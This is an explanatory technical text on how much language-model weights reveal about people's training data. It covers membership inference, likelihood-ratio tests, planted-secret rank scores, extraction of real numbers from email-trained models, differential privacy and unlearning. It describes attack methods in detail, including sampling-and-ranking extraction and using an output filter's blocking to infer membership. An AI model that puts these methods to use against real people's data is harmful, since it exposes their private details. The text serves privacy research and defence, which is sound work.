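In modular division, one rule gives every answer, so a network that has learned the rule gains nothing by memorising examples. Ordinary text contains both rules and isolated facts. A network can learn grammar from millions of sentences, but no rule gives the birthday of a person mentioned in a single document. Even with spare capacity and longer training, the network can predict that birthday in another document only if it has memorised the date. Song and Ye leave measuring generalisation time on such data to future work.

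## Judging what the weights reveal about a person's data

When a network memorises a detail about a person, such as their birthday, the harm to that person depends on what someone with access to the network can learn from it that they didn't already know.

### Membership, completion and reconstruction

Suppose a clinic trains a language model on its patients' letters. An attacker who already has a copy of a letter might find out that it was in the training data, and so that its subject was a patient there. This is called membership inference, and it can do harm even though the attacker learns nothing new about the letter's contents. An attacker who knows only a patient's name and date of birth might get the model to supply the diagnosis, and one who knows nothing about the patients might get it to write out an entire letter.

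One way to compare these attacks is by the number of bits the attacker lacks. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) give the example of a ten-digit phone number, which has about 33 unknown bits for someone who knows none of it and about 23 for someone who knows the three-digit area code. In membership inference, the attacker has the whole text and lacks only whether it was in the training data, which is 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely.

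Wei and colleagues added invented biographies to their training data, each with nine attributes, such as a name, a nationality and a birthday. The more of a biography the attacker already had, the more often the model supplied the rest. With the most helpful prompts, a model with 8 billion parameters was almost always right about biographies that had occurred 16 times in the data.

Attackers have also reconstructed training text without knowing any of it. Stock and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2 in which researchers generated 200,000 texts with each of several sampling methods. They kept the 100 that looked most like training data, for example because GPT-2 predicted them much better than a smaller model did, and looked them up with a search engine. In the best version, 66 of the 100 were real training text. Such an attack finds whatever the model happens to reproduce, so it is poorly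 suited to learning about a particular person.

### A threshold on the loss

The simplest membership test calculates the model's loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold. This works to some extent because of the generalisation gap, but loss usually varies far more between texts than it changes when the model trains on one of them. A common licence that takes 10 bits whether or not the model trained on it passes the test. A letter full of unusual names may fail even though training on it shortened its code from 400 bits to 350.

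Morris and colleagues measured how this test fares as the training set outgrows the network. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of training texts that get a "yes". With equal numbers of training and other texts, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5. (Always answering "yes" gives 0.67, so a score slightly above 0.5 doesn't indicate a useful test.) They fitted this law to their results:

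F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 / (1 + exp(0.034 × (*r* − 33.14)))).

The paper defines *r* as the network's capacity divided by the size of the dataset. This must be a mistake, because the score would then rise to about 1 as the dataset grew, but according to the text it falls to 0.5. Inverting the ratio gives the right limit. The units can be worked out from the paper's examples, which fit the constants to within about 2% if *r* is the number of bits of training data per parameter, counting each token as log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits.

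Morris and colleagues checked the law by training GPT-2 models of two sizes on datasets for which it predicts a score of 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Data bits per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 12 | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 49 | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 110 | 0.55 | 0.546 |
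| 124 million | 1.5 million | 12 | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 49 | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 110 | 0.55 | 0.534 |

The predictions are accurate at both ends of the range and off by 4 and 9 points in the middle. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the membership test is nearly useless once the data contain about 30 times as many bits as the network can hold. A model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter is far beyond that point. With less data, the test can succeed where extraction fails, as it did for the networks with a membership score of 0.97 and an extraction rate of zero.

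### Comparison models

A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), allows for differences between texts by comparing how well models trained with and without a particular text predict it. The tester trains many comparison models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have seen any given text. The tester then measures the losses of both groups on that text and judges which group the target's loss fits better.

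Suppose a letter takes an average of 150 bits to encode under models that were not trained on it and 140 under models that were, with a standard deviation of 5 bits in both groups. If the target model needs 141 bits, that result is about five times as likely if the model was trained on the letter than if it was not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the letter was in the training data should now be 83% sure that it was. This comparison uses the same baseline as counterfactual memorisation but applies it to a single target model.

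In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models to run this test on networks with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. After one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common training recipe, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699.

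At 20 tokens per parameter, the law predicts that the loss threshold will score practically 0.5, which is no better than chance. LiRA did clearly better than chance on such models, although the two scores are not on the same scale. The law therefore describes how well a crude test can do, and the weights may still hold evidence of membership when that test fails.

Doubling the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Training on the same data more than once made much more difference. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half of the data. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.797 after ten passes.

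Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so the clinic's model may be much more exposed than a large general one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models significantly more vulnerable.

Some impressive results for tests that need less computation on large models come from a flaw in the comparison. Researchers used articles from before a model's training cutoff as training texts and later articles as non-training texts, and reported AUCs of about 0.8. But a test can distinguish old articles from new ones by the dates and events in them, without detecting any memorisation. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by dividing a single pool of texts at random. Most outsiders can't use their method because they can't retrain a commercial model even once, so Hayes and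 colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for weaker attacks.

### Averages and individual people

A test with an AUC near 0.5 can still show almost certainly that a few people's data was used in training. Suppose a test flags 1% of the training texts and only one in 100,000 of the other texts, and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is about 0.505, but if it is run on equal numbers of training texts and other texts, 99.9% of the texts it flags will be training texts.

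The number of copies is one reason people's risks differ. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from little-read books into the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. They then applied the loss threshold to these passages, using passages they had left out for comparison.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | AUC of the loss threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
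| 256 | 1.0 |
| All inserted passages together | 0.629 |

The combined figure of 0.629 suggests a weak test, but someone whose text occurred 64 times has practically no protection against it.

Unusual content also affects how vulnerable a text is, as it affected the number of memorised bits in web text. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts most vulnerable to LiRA were often longer and contained rarer words. Texts that appeared late in training were also more vulnerable, presumably because the model had less time to forget them.

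Even this strong test gave unstable answers for most texts when Hayes and colleagues repeated it on models trained with different random seeds. For many training texts, the chance of a correct "yes" was close to one half, so the answer could change with the order of the training data. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence about a particular person unless the tester knows how often the test is wrong for texts like that person's.

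Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. None of those was practical to extract. For the easiest one, an attacker who had the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction, at least in this group, so a developer who tests only extraction can miss people at risk from membership inference.

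### Planted secrets

A developer can find out how a training procedure treats rare private details by planting some. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data and checked how the trained model ranked the true number among all the alternatives. With |R| equally likely candidates,

rank score = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

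There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a nine-digit secret ranked first scores 29.9 bits and one ranked 1,000th scores 19.9. The researchers call this measure exposure, but "exposure" often means an occurrence of a fact in training, so "rank score" is less confusing.

The score is the number of bits of information the model gives an attacker who can list the candidates and try them in order of probability. It has a built-in control, because a random number that was never in the training data is equally likely to take any rank. The chance that such a number scores at least *k* bits is about 2⁻ᵏ, so a score of at least 10 bits would occur by luck about once in 1,000 times.

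The rank can reveal more than the code length. Suppose a model gives the planted number a probability of one in a million and each alternative about one in a billion. The number's code length has fallen by only 10 bits, and an attacker who samples at random would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce it. But the number ranks first, so its rank score is 29.9 bits. A sender could transmit the rank instead of the digits, which means that the weights hold almost all the information about the number. The model's code length is only an upper bound on what remains unknown.

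Checking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that always extends the most probable partial number first. It found one planted number after about 100,000 queries. To save time, they also estimated scores from a curve fitted to the code lengths of random candidates. These estimates can exceed log₂ |R|. For secrets with about 30 bits of randomness, the search always found those with an estimated score above 33 and never found any with a score below 31.

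They also tested the method on real secrets by training small models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained credit card and social security numbers. They extracted three of ten such numbers, which had scores of 32, 48 and 52 bits. They could not extract one credit card number that scored 36 bits, since 16 digits contain 53 bits.

The volume of other training data made a large difference. Google trained a model on the emails of millions of users for Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Phrases planted once among a billion sequences had negligible scores, and even 10,000 copies raised the score to only 10 bits. By contrast, a model with 600,000 parameters trained repeatedly on 5 megabytes of news completely memorised a number planted once.

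The rank score can also detect memorisation that never shows up in a model's output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight increases in the probability of codes planted during fine-tuning, even when the model's answers do not contain them. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

Secrets have to be planted before training, and they show how the procedure treats random strings, which may differ from how it treats a given patient's letter. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm. If there are 16 equally likely diagnoses, a diagnosis contains only 4 bits of information, so its score can't exceed 4 even if the model reveals it completely.

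### A guarantee in bits

A low score for planted secrets doesn't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, because it restricts how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure has ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one record multiplies the probability that training produces a model in any given set by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

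Suppose one record contains a random secret with 2ᵇ equally likely values, and no other record says anything about it. The attacker looks at the trained model and makes one guess. The limit on their success follows in three steps:

1. For each value *s*, consider all the trained models that would lead the attacker to guess *s*. If training had left out the record, the probabilities of these groups of models would add up to at most 1, because the attacker makes only one guess.
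2. Including a record with the secret *s* multiplies the probability that the attacker guesses *s* by at most e^ε.
3. Averaging over all 2ᵇ values gives a chance of a correct guess of at most e^ε × 2⁻ᵇ.

Without the model, the chance of success is 2⁻ᵇ. The model therefore improves this chance by a factor of at most e^ε, or log₂ e^ε ≈ 1.44ε bits. In membership inference, evidence from the model can likewise multiply the odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. The table gives the highest possible chance of success for some values of ε.

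| ε | Bits gained | Membership (50% beforehand) | One of 16 diagnoses (6.25% beforehand) | Nine-digit number (one in a billion beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 17% | 1 in 368 million |
| 2 | 2.9 | 88% | 46% | 1 in 135 million |
| 8 | 11.5 | 99.97% | no limit | 1 in 335,000 |
| 20 | 28.9 | almost 100% | no limit | 49% |

At an ε of 8, the guarantee hardly limits membership inference, but it still protects a nine-digit number well. Stock and colleagues also argue that length partly protects long secrets, and that the secrets most at risk are those that were already easy to guess. A diagnosis is therefore much harder to protect than an account number.

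Developers usually achieve differential privacy by modifying each training step. They calculate the change that each example would make to the weights, shrink it if it exceeds a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. With the usual bell-shaped noise, the guarantee needs a small allowance, δ, which raises the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing a random secret to e^ε × 2⁻ᵇ + δ.

Stock and colleagues obtain a more precise limit from Rényi differential privacy, which measures the difference between the two sets of trained models in another way. For each order α greater than 1, the procedure has a privacy budget *d*, and the leakage is at most

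*d* × (α − 1) / (α × ln 2) + *b*/α bits.

With an α of 10 and a *d* of 2, at most 5.6 bits of a 30-bit secret can leak. The tester can calculate this limit for many values of α and use the lowest result. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for attacks in which an approximate reconstruction counts as a success.

### Repeated records

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a secret occurs in *k* records, removing all of them takes *k* steps, and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. The limit on the chance of a correct guess rises to e^(*k*ε) × 2⁻ᵇ, and the possible gain rises to 1.44*k*ε bits. At an ε of 2, ten copies have the same effect as an ε of 20 with one copy, which gives an attacker up to a 49% chance of guessing a nine-digit number.

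Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a nine-digit number that appears in a single sequence, this limits the chance of a correct guess to about one in 133 million. But the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, the limit rises to about one in 800. Most sources contributed a document fewer than three times, and a real attack would probably succeed much less often than the limit allows.

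A person's details may also appear on many web pages, which counting identical sequences would not reveal. To protect the person and not just a sequence, the developer would have to treat everything about that person as one record. This is feasible for emails or clinic letters, which come with an account or patient number, but very difficult for web text.

### The cost of private training

Of the remedies discussed here, only differential privacy limits how many bits an attacker can gain from a record, whatever the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested it by planting a nine-digit number in the training data.

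| Training | ε | Loss on new text | Rank score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of a billion gives no meaningful guarantee, yet the score was close to what a number outside the training data would get. Limiting each example's influence and adding very little noise was enough to stop this attack. This is encouraging for developers who can't use a small ε, but the evidence comes from one kind of attack and a small model.

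VaultGemma shows the loss of accuracy at a larger scale. Its developers prompted it with 50-token prefixes from about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate copies in its output. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared produced some. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of easier science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. The team rates VaultGemma's overall performance as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The large loss on factual questions fits Feldman's theory, since many facts are rare, but the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

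Some developers use private training only for fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data, but whatever the model memorised before remains in the weights. The clinic could protect its letters this way, but not anything the original model had already learned about its patients from the web.

### Removing text before training

If a developer finds and deletes every copy of a secret in the training data, the model can't learn any bits directly from it. Carlini and colleagues point out that lists of forbidden patterns miss secrets with unusual formats or typing errors. They also tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of the data and removing sentences that one model predicted much better than the other. This missed some secrets, and it can't work for a secret that occurs in both halves.

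Deduplication leaves one copy of a text, so the model has fewer chances to learn from it. In the experiment with book passages, going from 64 copies to one lowers the AUC from 0.996 to 0.539. But deduplication doesn't limit what the model learns from the remaining copy, which a small model can memorise completely if it makes enough passes over the data. It also doesn't remove different documents that mention the same fact. Deduplication works well with private training, because having fewer copies strengthens the privacy guarantee for each person.

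### Output filters

A filter that blocks exact copies of training data in a model's output does not change the weights, so someone who has downloaded them can run the model without the filter. The filter also misses near-verbatim copies, such as the passages that Cooper and colleagues extracted from OLMo 2.

A filter that blocks every exact copy of a training passage can make membership inference easier. An attacker can ask the model to repeat someone's letter and learn from whether the filter blocks the output whether the letter was in the training data, even if the model memorised nothing about it. This test would be especially precise if the filter let near-copies through and blocked only exact ones.

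### Unlearning

Ideally, unlearning would give a passage the same code length it would have under a model that had never seen it, and change nothing else. Making the code much longer than that is no safer, because an unusually bad prediction can also reveal that the developer had something to remove.

Wei and colleagues could check unlearning against a matching model trained without the inserted texts. They applied three unlearning methods to half of the book passages and biographies that had occurred 256 times, and tried to preserve the other half. No method brought the targeted texts to the level of the matching model while leaving the rest intact. All three worsened the model's predictions for the passages and biographies it was supposed to keep, and for similar ones it had never seen, because they had removed some knowledge of these kinds of text along with the chosen items.

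Optimised prompts may still recover a passage that a model no longer completes, as the tests on supposedly forgotten material showed. A developer who wants to confirm that a person's record is gone should therefore compare the record's code length under the model with its code length under a model trained without it, and run the rank test on any secret the record contains. For a large model, training the comparison model may take as much compute as retraining the original without the record, which would remove the record for certain.
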